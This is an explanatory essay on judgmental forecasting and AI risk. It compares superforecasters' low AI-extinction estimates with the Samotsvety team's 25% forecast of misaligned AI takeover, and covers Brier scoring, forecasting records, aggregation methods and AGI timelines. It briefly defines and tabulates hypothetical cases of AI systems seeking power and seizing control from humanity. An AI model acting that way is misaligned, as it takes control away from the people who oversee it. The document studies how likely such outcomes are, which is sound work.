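# Highly rated forecasters who assign high probabilities to AI catastrophe

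## The argument from forecasting skill to low AI risk

Judgmental forecasters assign numerical probabilities to future events and later check them against what happened. Most of their questions concern elections, wars, prices or epidemics and close within a year or two. In the 2020s, some of the best forecasters also estimated how likely artificial intelligence is to bring disaster on humanity this century, and their estimates differed widely.

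In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 "superforecasters" and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. In September 2022 Samotsvety (2022), a team of highly ranked amateur forecasters, published a combined estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other disaster comes first. A takeover could leave everyone alive, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable and don't necessarily contradict each other. But they are far enough apart to raise the question of what a forecaster's good record implies about AI risk.

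### Superforecasters, platforms and tournaments

The word "superforecaster" comes from a competition that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions, most of them about events a month to a year away. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the competition with thousands of volunteers recruited online. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them on teams together. About 70% of them kept the status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if the rankings had been pure luck.

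A successor company, Good Judgment Inc, still certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts. The title applies to people the project or the company has certified, and many excellent forecasters lack it. Only a few of Samotsvety's members hold it.

The company has published its own evidence that the title "superforecaster" reflects forecasting skill. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) compares same-day forecasts by superforecasters and the public on 108 questions open to both groups. The superforecasters' average error was 35.9% lower. The comparison group was fairly easy to beat, since it consisted of anyone who had signed up to a website, and its average member had tried fewer than three of the 108 questions. But comparing same-day forecasts is a strength of the study, because it prevented either group from benefiting from later news.

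That website, Good Judgment Open, is a forecasting platform. Such platforms post questions with deadlines and written rules for settling the answers, collect probabilities from users, and score those probabilities at resolution, when the outcome is known. Other relevant platforms are INFER, formerly CSET-Foretell, and Metaculus, which also publishes a "community prediction", the combined forecast of everyone who answered a question. A tournament, which Good Judgment Open calls a "challenge", is a fixed set of questions with a ranking at the end.

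### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Code an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, take the gap between the forecast and that number, square it, and average over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives an example in which a forecaster puts the chance of snow at 75% on one day and 92% on the next, and it snows on both. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.25² = 0.0625 and 0.08² = 0.0064, and their average, the Brier score, is about 0.034. If the second day had stayed dry, its squared gap would have been 0.92² = 0.8464 and the average about 0.454. That one confident miss would have made the score worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every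 question.

Some platforms use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no snow" as well as "snow", so the score on a yes/no question is double. The two snowy days would score 0.069, and a forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.5. Good Judgment Open uses this version, as did the IARPA tournament, so comparing scores from different places requires knowing which scale each one uses.

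Squaring the gap also rewards honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a naive alternative in which the score is the probability placed on the correct outcome, with higher being better. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can then expect a score of 0.68 by saying 80% and 0.80 by saying 100%, so exaggerating improves their expected score. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%. In general, a person who believes p and announces f expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

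A raw Brier score depends on how hard the questions were. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a relative Brier score that adjusts for this. It subtracts the median user's score on the same question from the forecaster's own, then multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the median user. Skipped questions count as zero, so forecasters are not penalized for avoiding a topic.

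A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they gave a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Karvetski found an average calibration error of 0.068 for the public and 0.014 for superforecasters. The public did badly at low probabilities, where events it gave an average chance of 0.4% happened about 6.5% of the time.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Kokotajlo compares a person who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time with one who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the 0-to-2 scale the first scores 0.32, in the middle of the tournament's field, and the second scores about 0.13, close to the best. The second person is better at telling events that will happen from events that won't.

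Karvetski concluded from 108 questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days, that a reader can take a superforecaster's probability at "face value". Applying this conclusion to a question about the year 2100 means extrapolating far beyond that timescale.

### Four kinds of AI disaster

People who compare estimates of AI risk often compare answers to different questions. Four events need separate names.

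- **AI extinction**: AI reduces the human population below 5,000. This is the XPT's definition, and it doesn't require the death of every last person.
- **AI catastrophe**: AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The time limit matters. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades over it, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify.
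- **Misaligned AI takeover**: AI systems with goals that people did not intend take control from humanity, whether or not anyone dies.
- **Existential catastrophe**: extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's wording is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

Four invented cases show how they come apart.

| What happens | AI extinction | AI catastrophe | Misaligned AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
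|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control for good, end human self-government and leave people alive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists release a pathogen that an AI designed; a billion people die in two years and society recovers | No | Yes | No | No |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to make a tyranny permanent, without mass killing | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems seize control for good and kill all but a thousand people within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

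The first row applies to the two headline numbers. A person could consistently give 25% for takeover and 0.38% for extinction by supposing that only about one takeover in 66 leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The arithmetic doesn't show that this view is sensible or that any real forecaster holds it, but it does show that part of the gap between the superforecasters and Samotsvety could come from differences in the questions rather than in the forecasters.

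### The inference in steps

Within days of the XPT's publication, readers were drawing a lesson from it. TeddyW's forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* set the superforecasters' median beside the higher one from AI experts, recalled that superforecasters had outpredicted experts in Tetlock's earlier work, and concluded: "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk." ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.) Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

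1. On questions with known outcomes, superforecasters have been more accurate than other people, domain experts included.
2. People who are more accurate on such questions are probably also more accurate about AI risk.
3. Superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 well below 1%.
4. So people with much higher estimates should lower them.

The third premise only states a median. The first is well supported when forecasters are compared with the general public, but less so when they are compared with experts. One reply to TeddyW objected that the best-known comparison combined the Good Judgment Project forecasters' predictions with the project's own algorithm, but combined the experts' predictions through a thinly traded prediction market. According to the same reply, the two groups did about equally well when both traded in prediction markets.

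The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kokotajlo reports that people who did well on one sort of question in the IARPA tournament tended to do well on the others, across regions, formats and durations, which looks more like a general skill than a knack for one subject. But all those questions were short-range, and Hadshar concedes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to events unlike anything in the past. The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, also acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that there are limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with "rare or unprecedented events".

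The argument can also support deferring to superforecasters only in part. A commenter on *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable*, a LessWrong discussion, summarizes it as a case for deferring "partially", and then rejects it. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of an AI disaster.) Alexander took the argument more seriously. He had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, and he wrote that the tournament seemed almost designed to take away his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which was still more than fifty times the median superforecaster's.

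### A universal claim and a statistical one

Many people generalize from the XPT result and conclude that forecasting skill itself points towards low AI risk. This claim can mean two things, and evidence against one is hardly evidence against the other.

In the universal version of the argument, all good forecasters give low estimates of AI risk, so a high estimate would be a sign that the person who gave it isn't a good forecaster. In the statistical version, better forecasters tend to give lower estimates than worse ones, though there can be many exceptions.

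One clear exception would disprove the universal version, and the first reply to TeddyW offered a candidate. Its writer knew "a bunch of excellent forecasters" with much higher estimates and named Samotsvety. If the team's record is as good as its reputation, the universal version is false, at least if "AI risk" includes takeover. Someone who meant only extinction could still defend it, because the 25% is not an extinction estimate. But few people who make the argument define the event that carefully, and they usually take it as reassurance about losing control of the world as well as about dying.

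A few excellent forecasters with high estimates barely weaken the statistical version of the argument. Suppose that 80 of the 100 more accurate forecasters put AI risk below 1%, and only 50 of the 100 less accurate ones do. Adding eleven superb forecasters who all say 25% lowers the share of low estimates in the accurate group from 80% to 72%, still far above the other group's 50%. A team that someone remembers because its estimates are high is also not a representative sample of good forecasters. Another commenter made roughly this point to the person who had brought up Samotsvety: "Perhaps your sampling techniques are better than Tetlock's then."

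The same complaint applies to attempts to argue for the opposite trend. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noticed that Alexander had singled out a handful of forecasters for standout results in his yearly contest, and that three of them, Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford, had higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader suggested that the methods that beat superforecasters might also yield higher estimates of AI risk, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that the people in it moved in overlapping communities.

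Testing the statistical version of the argument requires accuracy scores and risk estimates from the same large group of people. The XPT is a rare source of both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' risk estimates with their accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve, and found correlations close to zero.

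Samotsvety does pose a problem for the four-step argument itself. If the team replaces the superforecasters in each premise, the conclusion becomes that people with low estimates should raise them. Samotsvety's front page offers support for this substitution, quoting Alexander as saying that if tournaments exist to show whom to trust, "the science has spoken", and the answer is Samotsvety. An appeal to skill can't settle a dispute between two skilled sides unless one is clearly more skilled or has the kind of skill that suits the question.

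### Tournament records and survey answers

The high risk estimates were made outside formal tournaments, but the forecasters who made them mostly have tournament records. Samotsvety's members earned their reputations largely in scored competition, on CSET-Foretell and its successor INFER, on Good Judgment Open and in Metaculus tournaments. Jonathan Mann, who contributed to the AI estimates, is a certified superforecaster, and Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists his Good Judgment Open Brier score as 0.156 against a median of 0.246.

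The 25% figure came from a more casual process. Eli Lifland, one of the team's founders, sent the members a survey, and eleven people answered. He published the combined results without written reasons because the forecasters were short of time. In the XPT, by contrast, participants worked through four stages over several months, argued in teams and could win prizes for good written rationales. This suggests that more structured effort went into the superforecasters' number, but it gives little reason to think they were better forecasters. The organisers could not score the 0.38% against the actual outcome, since the question runs to 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say.

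## How Samotsvety and similar teams earned their track records

Samotsvety began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland forecast as a team on a small website called Foretell. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the site as a pilot. According to CSET's *Future Indices*, the aim was to use crowd forecasts to inform policy on technology and security. The three founders later invited other forecasters, mostly people with strong scores on Good Judgment Open and a few they knew socially.

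By 2022, a University of Maryland laboratory had taken over Foretell and was running it as INFER, with a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (INFER, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2022). RAND, the American think tank, then took it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has since closed the site, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions from seven seasons.

### Two winning seasons

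Samotsvety won both the first season, which ran from February 2020 to March 2021, and the second, which ran from March to December 2021. The platform ranked teams by relative Brier score, so lower scores were better. Samotsvety posted its results in September 2022 and later revised the figures for 2021 (Samotsvety, 2022).

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
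| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, as posted in September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
| 2021, as posted later | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

Samotsvety doesn't explain the revision. The most likely cause is that many questions from the 2021 season were still open in September 2022. Lifland's score sheet, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative kept online, includes seven questions that closed after that month, and together they improved his total by 0.53. The largest gain came from a question about whether the Chinese politician Chen Min'er would sit on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022. Late results like these would also have changed the other teams' totals, and both of the other figures did change.

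The founders also did well individually, though less dramatically. They finished fifth, sixth and seventh in the 2020 season, and were first, third and fourth in the 2021 season as of September 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked only 152 people in the first season and 397 in the second. The rankings may have changed later, because Samotsvety credits Lifland with first place in both seasons as of February 2024, which conflicts with the founders' 2020 placements above.

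### What a score of −3.259 means

The score of −3.259 must be a running total rather than an average, because Brier scores on this kind of platform run from 0 to 2 and nobody can beat the median user by more than 2 points on a question. Good Judgment Open adds up a user's relative scores on all the questions in a challenge, and INFER describes its leaderboard score as cumulative and measured against the crowd. Cultivate Labs built the software for both sites, so their scoring rules are probably the same or very similar.

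Lifland's scores show how such a total builds up. On 36 questions that closed between January 2022 and September 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave him relative scores totaling −2.34, or about −0.065 per question. He beat the median on 25 of the 36, and four questions accounted for just over half of the total. His average edge is modest on any one question. If the median user gives a 70% chance to an event that happens, that user scores 0.18. Someone who said 76% from the first day scores about 0.115, which is 0.065 better. Fifty questions with that edge would produce a total of about −3.25.

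The platform must have done more than add up the members' scores to get the team's score. Molly Hickman, who later joined Samotsvety, finished eighth in 2020 with −0.529. The three founders finished above her, so their scores must add up to −1.587 or better, but the team's score was −0.912. The platform may have averaged the members' scores or scored one combined forecast for the team.

Scott Alexander wrote that Samotsvety had won "by an absolutely obscene margin" and repeated the team's description of itself as about twice as good as the runner-up. But the ratio of the two teams' scores doesn't mean much, because the scores are measured relative to the median user, and beating the median user by twice as much doesn't mean making half the error. If both teams had answered the same 50 questions in 2021 and the median user had averaged a Brier score of 0.30, Samotsvety's total of −3.259 would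 correspond to an average Brier score of about 0.235, and the runner-up's −0.889 to about 0.282. Samotsvety's error would then be 17% lower, which is a clear win but a much smaller one than the ratio of the totals suggests.

The teams probably didn't answer the same questions, and that matters because skipped questions and inactive days add nothing to the total. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forum essay about Good Judgment Open, argues that for anyone who is beating the crowd, the score partly measures activity. Answering every question on the day it opens improves a good forecaster's rank even if their judgement is no better.

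Leaderboard totals can badly mix up different kinds of performance. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard from late 2024, the leader had −0.93 from 21 questions, the runner-up had −0.82 from two, and the third-place forecaster had −0.76 from one.

Activity alone can't explain Samotsvety's wins. Someone who is no better than the median user gains nothing on average by answering more questions, and someone who is worse loses more with each one. A user whom the RAND Forecasting Initiative placed 328th in 2021, for example, had a total of +1.32. To reach −3.259, a team has to be more accurate than the crowd and answer many questions. The totals don't show how much of Samotsvety's lead over other serious teams came from greater accuracy and how much from answering more questions. The professional forecasters' −0.267 could mean that they were only slightly better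 than the crowd or that they answered few questions.

The other worry is that a good record may reflect luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* reports that its author finished anywhere from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile on different sets of questions. The best result came from a set of about a dozen. On many of them the author gave about 20% where the crowd gave 40%, and none of the events happened. Even if 20% was exactly right, the chance that ten such independent events would all fail to happen is only about 11%.

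Samotsvety's record is stronger than that. The team won the first two seasons and was leading the third in September 2022. Lifland's score sheets list 20 to 40 questions for the first season and 40 to 60 for the second. That is still a smaller sample than the one used to award the superforecaster title. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report that a typical Good Judgment Project season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

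### The members' own scores

A team of three earned the INFER wins, but eleven people answered the survey that produced the 25% figure for AI takeover. The other members' reputations come mostly from their results at Good Judgment Open.

Samotsvety gives Good Judgment Open scores for 12 of its 16 listed members, along with the median user's score on the same questions. The ratio of a member's score to the median user's ranges from 0.63 (Jonathan Mann) to 0.82 (@belikewater). The average ratio is about 0.73, so a typical member's error was about 27% lower than the median user's.

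The ratio of a forecaster's score to the median user's score is more informative than the raw score. Vidur Kapur has a better ratio (0.74) than @belikewater, even though his raw score of 0.276 is much worse than @belikewater's 0.208. Kapur had picked harder questions, on which the median user scored 0.372.

These ratios somewhat overstate the members' skill, because the founders invited people based on such scores. People selected for a good past record have probably had some good luck, and will tend to do a little worse afterwards. Inactivity can instead make a score understate skill, because Good Judgment Open carries an old forecast forward until the user changes it, so someone who stops visiting is still scored on outdated forecasts. Samotsvety notes that Sam Glover's score got significantly worse after he became inactive in late 2021.

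The 27% isn't directly comparable to the 35.9% by which superforecasters beat the public in Karvetski's study, because the two figures have different baselines. Karvetski used the public's average error, which a few terrible forecasts can inflate. The 27% is relative to the median user, who is harder to beat.

Some members have also won individual competitions. Jared Leibowich came first out of 7,000 in Good Judgment Open's "In the News 2021" challenge. Juan Cambeiro won a Covid-19 forecasting tournament run by IARPA. Pablo Stafforini and Lifland have each won tournaments on Metaculus. The team's fourth place on the betting site Insight Prediction is weaker evidence, because Samotsvety says it came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

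A growing share of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters. The team's page listed 4 of 14 members as superforecasters in September 2022, and the version with entries up to April 2024 lists 8 of 16. Good Judgment has therefore selected half the team through its own process, which is useful outside confirmation of their skill. The overlap also makes "Samotsvety versus the superforecasters" a slightly misleading description of the disagreement over AI.

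### Professional forecasters and the Swift Centre

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes INFER "Pros" as forecasters with strong records over time who received a monthly stipend and worked in small teams. Some Pros also belong to Samotsvety, so they are not a fully independent benchmark for the group. Mann, @belikewater, Tolga Bilge and Chinmay Ingalagavi appear on Samotsvety's list as INFER Pros, and the first three are also superforecasters.

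Metaculus has its own Pro Forecaster programme, which was already running when Dempsey reviewed 2022 in *Metaculus Year in Review*. Much of the public evidence of these forecasters' skill comes from contests against AI forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines four quarterly contests with other Metaculus analyses, found the Pros more accurate than the AI systems, which were about as accurate as the Metaculus community prediction. Similarly, in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that on 464 Metaculus questions the best language models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. So a small, carefully chosen group can be more accurate than a large open crowd, as Samotsvety's results also suggest. But none of these contests compared the Metaculus professionals with Samotsvety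 or the superforecasters.

The Swift Centre also publishes forecasts by people with good records. Leibowich and Bilge have forecast for both it and Samotsvety, so agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than agreement between groups with no forecasters in common.

### Does Samotsvety beat the superforecasters?

When Lifland published Samotsvety's AI forecasts in September 2022, he said he was fairly confident that the team was better than a combined forecast from superforecasters, in general and probably especially on AI, though he also said he was biased. When asked for evidence, he first cited the INFER results, then two superforecaster predictions that he considered bad.

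One of the two was about Covid, where the superforecasters had put only 14% on the seven-day average of new cases passing 140,000. A reader who had followed the pandemic closely agreed that they should have seen it coming, and at around the same time had put 98% on a single day above 100,000 cases. But the reader was not persuaded that this was strong evidence about superforecasters in general. Anyone who looks back through an elite group's forecasts will find some that were obviously wrong, so a fair test would choose the questions before looking at the answers.

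Lifland agreed that such a test would be better. He hadn't had many forecasts to search through, though. He had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years, and it showed only about five forecasts at a time. Outsiders can't easily do the fair test either, because Good Judgment keeps the great majority of superforecasters' predictions private.

The reader suspected that the superforecasters hadn't tried very hard on the Covid question. A superforecaster agreed that this happens, because superforecasters have little incentive to research every question in depth. Lifland asked why it couldn't also be a prediction error. The reader granted that it could, since people who had been watching the British outbreak had a useful precedent that others may have missed. If effort is the main difference, Samotsvety's advantage should appear on questions that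 its members care enough about to study. The same superforecaster thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group in that respect, but said it lacked the diversity of Good Judgment's or Metaculus' forecasters and the more sophisticated methods those organisations use to combine forecasts.

Another argument in Samotsvety's favour is based on Lifland's personal record on Metaculus, which began with Covid questions in 2020 according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. His record was roughly level with the community prediction: slightly worse when questions resolved and better when averaged over the whole time they were open. One commenter inferred that a group of forecasters as good as Lifland would beat the community prediction comfortably. That is plausible, since averaging several good forecasts usually cancels out some of their errors. But the averaged-over-time comparison is a little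 unfair to the community, which has few forecasters in a question's early days, and the inference doesn't show how Samotsvety compares with superforecasters, whose forecasts also benefit from averaging.

A direct contest would settle the matter. Both groups would answer the same questions on the same days without seeing each other's forecasts, and the organisers would compare the average error of each group's combined forecast. In 2022 Lifland said he would be excited to see such a contest. The INFER results are a poor substitute because they compare total scores, which depend on how active forecasters were, and because INFER's professionals were not a panel of superforecasters.

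On this evidence, Samotsvety belongs in the same class as the superforecasters, though the case for ranking it above them is weak. It is therefore a counterexample to the universal claim as it applies to AI takeover.

### Subjects and time horizons

Samotsvety's INFER record covers mostly questions that closed within about a year. In the first season, the RAND Forecasting Initiative scored Lifland on the opening price of GameStop shares on a particular Tuesday, the share of a type of US work visa going to Chinese nationals, and whether China's forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea. The second season included questions on the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, and the level of trade between the United States and China. The longest window on his available score sheets was four years, for a question on whether the US government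 would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook, and that question closed after less than three. Elsewhere, the members' records lean towards Covid, elections and news events.

Of 56 INFER questions on Lifland's score sheets, 14 were about AI in some way, and his average edge on those (−0.048) was almost the same as on all 56 (−0.047). Three questions account for his entire advantage on the AI set: how much money facial recognition companies would raise, how many job adverts would ask for machine learning skills, and how much of the news coverage of AI would be about privacy and security. The others were about such things as military research contracts, numbers of papers and corporate press releases. None of the 14 concerned what an AI system would be able to do or whether one would cause harm.

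## What Samotsvety forecast about AI, and how the numbers were combined

The 25% figure for AI takeover came from two requests in 2022. Eli Lifland reviewed William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and mentioned that his teammates took AI risk more seriously than he had expected. In the comments, Peter Wildeford asked for their numbers. Separately, the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked for the team's views on three questions of its own. Lifland put all five questions into one survey and published the results on 9 September 2022.

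### The September 2022 survey

The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the eleven members' answers.

| Question | Condition | Combined forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before "APS" AI arrives | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | No catastrophe before it arrives | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
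| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 45–80% |

"APS" is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's abbreviation for AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For AGI, members used the Future Fund's definition. Under that definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems are transforming the economy or society as profoundly as they would if a computer program could do any human's job, including running a company, for $25 an hour or less.

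The 25% takeover forecast assumes that no nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster stops AI development first. Without that assumption, the figure would be lower. If the chance of avoiding such a disaster were 90%, for example, it would be 22.5%. Some members may have thought a disaster considerably more likely than 10%. At least one member gave 99.5% for transformative AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, but nobody went above 80% for AGI by 2100 without that assumption. Differences between the definitions of transformative AI and AGI could explain part of the drop.

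The 38% is higher than the 25% partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving fairly soon. It also covers a wider set of outcomes. Samotsvety's post says it includes any existential catastrophe caused by AI, though Lifland put most of the weight on misaligned takeover. The question sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe. A rough calculation suggests the two forecasts are roughly consistent. If takeover requires transformative AI, then 25% for takeover and 81% for transformative AI imply a takeover risk of about 31% once the technology exists, a little below the 38% for the broader question.

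The Future Fund later published its own answers, which were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, a member of its staff. He gave 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Samotsvety's forecasts were higher on all three, although Beckstead's 15% excludes catastrophes in which people stay in control of the AI. The group of generalist forecasters was therefore more worried than a staff member at a fund that had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk.

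### How eleven answers became one

Samotsvety combined the forecasts on each question with a trimmed geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p), so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The calculation has four steps:

1. Drop the single highest and the single lowest forecast.
2. Turn each remaining probability into odds.
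3. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts left.
4. Turn the result back into a probability with p = odds/(1 + odds).

Here is an invented example with five forecasts of 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 91.5%. The first step removes the 3% and the 91.5%. The other three become odds of 0.111, 0.25 and 0.667, whose product is 0.0185. The cube root of that is 0.265, which converts back to a probability of about 21%. The plain average of all five forecasts is 33%.

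In the example, most of the difference comes from dropping the 91.5%. Trimming mattered less in the real survey, which had eleven forecasts. Nine of them produced the 25% takeover figure, and the two left out must be the ends of the published range, 3% and 91.5%. Including them raises the result to about 27%, so the figure doesn't depend on one extremely worried member. According to Samotsvety's list of posts, the team had already dropped the highest and lowest forecasts in March 2022, when it estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London.

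The case for using odds is clearest with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 0.1%. If the second forecaster switches to 0.01%, a far more confident claim, the plain average stays at about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.6% to 0.5%. If news should double every forecaster's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so the result is the same whether the forecasters update before or after their answers are combined. The method also has some empirical support. A forum user who tried several methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, weighting all forecasts equally, got a Brier score of 0.130 from the geometric mean of odds and 0.138 from the plain average (lower is better).

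*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average of probabilities instead of the geometric mean of odds. Its example is someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. If exactly one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, then 5.5% is the correct answer.

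The best method for the takeover question depends on why the members disagreed. A method that responds strongly to very low or very high answers makes sense when forecasters hold different information, because such an answer may reflect something the others don't know. But most of these members had read and discussed the same report on AI risk, so the gap between 3% and 91.5% probably came from different judgements of the same arguments. That is closer to the case of two experts of whom one is right. The plain average of all eleven answers was probably 29% or somewhat more (it would be 29% if the middle nine averaged 25%). Switching methods would therefore move the headline number by perhaps five or ten percentage points, which is small compared with the disagreement between members that remains under any method of averaging.

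### From 38% if AGI arrives to a total risk

People sometimes quote the 38% as if it were the team's overall estimate of AI doom. It applies only to futures in which AGI arrives by 2070, so getting a total means multiplying it by the chance of AGI by 2070. Lifland didn't ask for that chance. But a later deadline can only make an event more likely, so it must lie between the 32% for AGI within 20 years (by late 2042) and the 73% for AGI by 2100. The two limits are:

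0.38 × 0.32 ≈ 12%

0.38 × 0.73 ≈ 28%

The implied risk of an existential catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2070 is therefore roughly 12 to 28%. If the chance of AGI rose steadily between 2042 and 2100, it would be about 52% by 2070, and the risk would be about 20%.

These figures omit any danger from AGI that arrives after 2070, so the total risk from AI should be somewhat higher. They are also approximate because multiplying two group averages isn't the same as averaging each member's own product. For example, if one hypothetical forecaster gives 90% for AGI by 2070 and 60% for catastrophe if it arrives, the product is 54%. If another gives 30% and 10%, the product is 3%. The average of the two products is 28.5%, but multiplying the average chance of AGI (60%) by the average conditional risk (35%) gives only 21%. If the members who expected AGI soonest also thought it most dangerous,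 the range of 12 to 28% is too low. Samotsvety published only the combined figures and the ranges, not the individual answers needed to check this.

Even so, the converted range is useful because it comes from separate questions with a different definition of the technology and is still around the 25% forecast for takeover.

### What the members had read

Before forecasting, the members spent a few weekly meetings going section by section through Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines whether capable AI agents would seek power over people and whether they would succeed. Most had at least read it, though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched Carlsmith's presentation. About five members had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had done undergraduate research on making AI systems robust against adversarial inputs and then worked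 at Ought, which was using AI to improve open-ended reasoning.

Lifland had expected the discussions to produce "tons of skepticism". Instead, almost everyone seemed to put at least a 5% chance on power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many put at least 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the later 25%, which came from a survey that covered thirty more years and assumed no earlier catastrophe.

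Reading a long argument for a danger and then discussing it for weeks could raise a group's estimates, whether or not the argument is sound. The wide range of estimates, from 3% to 91.5%, is some evidence that members weren't simply copying one another, but it doesn't rule out a shift that affected everyone. The combined estimate was 14% among the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and Lifland's own estimate was 35%.

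The disagreement is hard to interpret without published reasons. A member who gave 3% might have doubted that advanced AI would arrive this century, thought that its makers would learn to control it, or expected governments to shut down dangerous systems. Later events could support one of these views and undermine another, but an outsider can't tell which members have been right so far without knowing their reasons.

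### Earlier AGI dates in January 2023

On 21 January 2023 the team met to revise its forecasts of when AGI would arrive, at the request of Epoch, a research group that was reviewing AI timelines. Samotsvety (2023) lists eight anonymous individual forecasts and several ways of combining them.

| AGI arrives by | Combined forecast | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 20% | 40% |
| 2050 | 63% | 44% | 75% |
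| 2100 | 81% | 67% | 93% |

The years by which members gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. The combined forecasts in the table are plain averages. Using the geometric mean of odds instead gives almost the same results (30%, 63% and 82%), because these forecasts were much closer together than the ones on takeover.

The team now gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, whereas four months earlier it had given 32% by late 2042. Samotsvety described the older numbers as "a bit lower", while *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls the new dates "considerably earlier", which seems fairer. The forecasters were nearly the same people both times. They attributed the change to more time for thought, hands-on use of the latest AI systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about a further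 investment in OpenAI. They also relied less on general base rates and more on working through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan, though some members still gave the base rates substantial weight.

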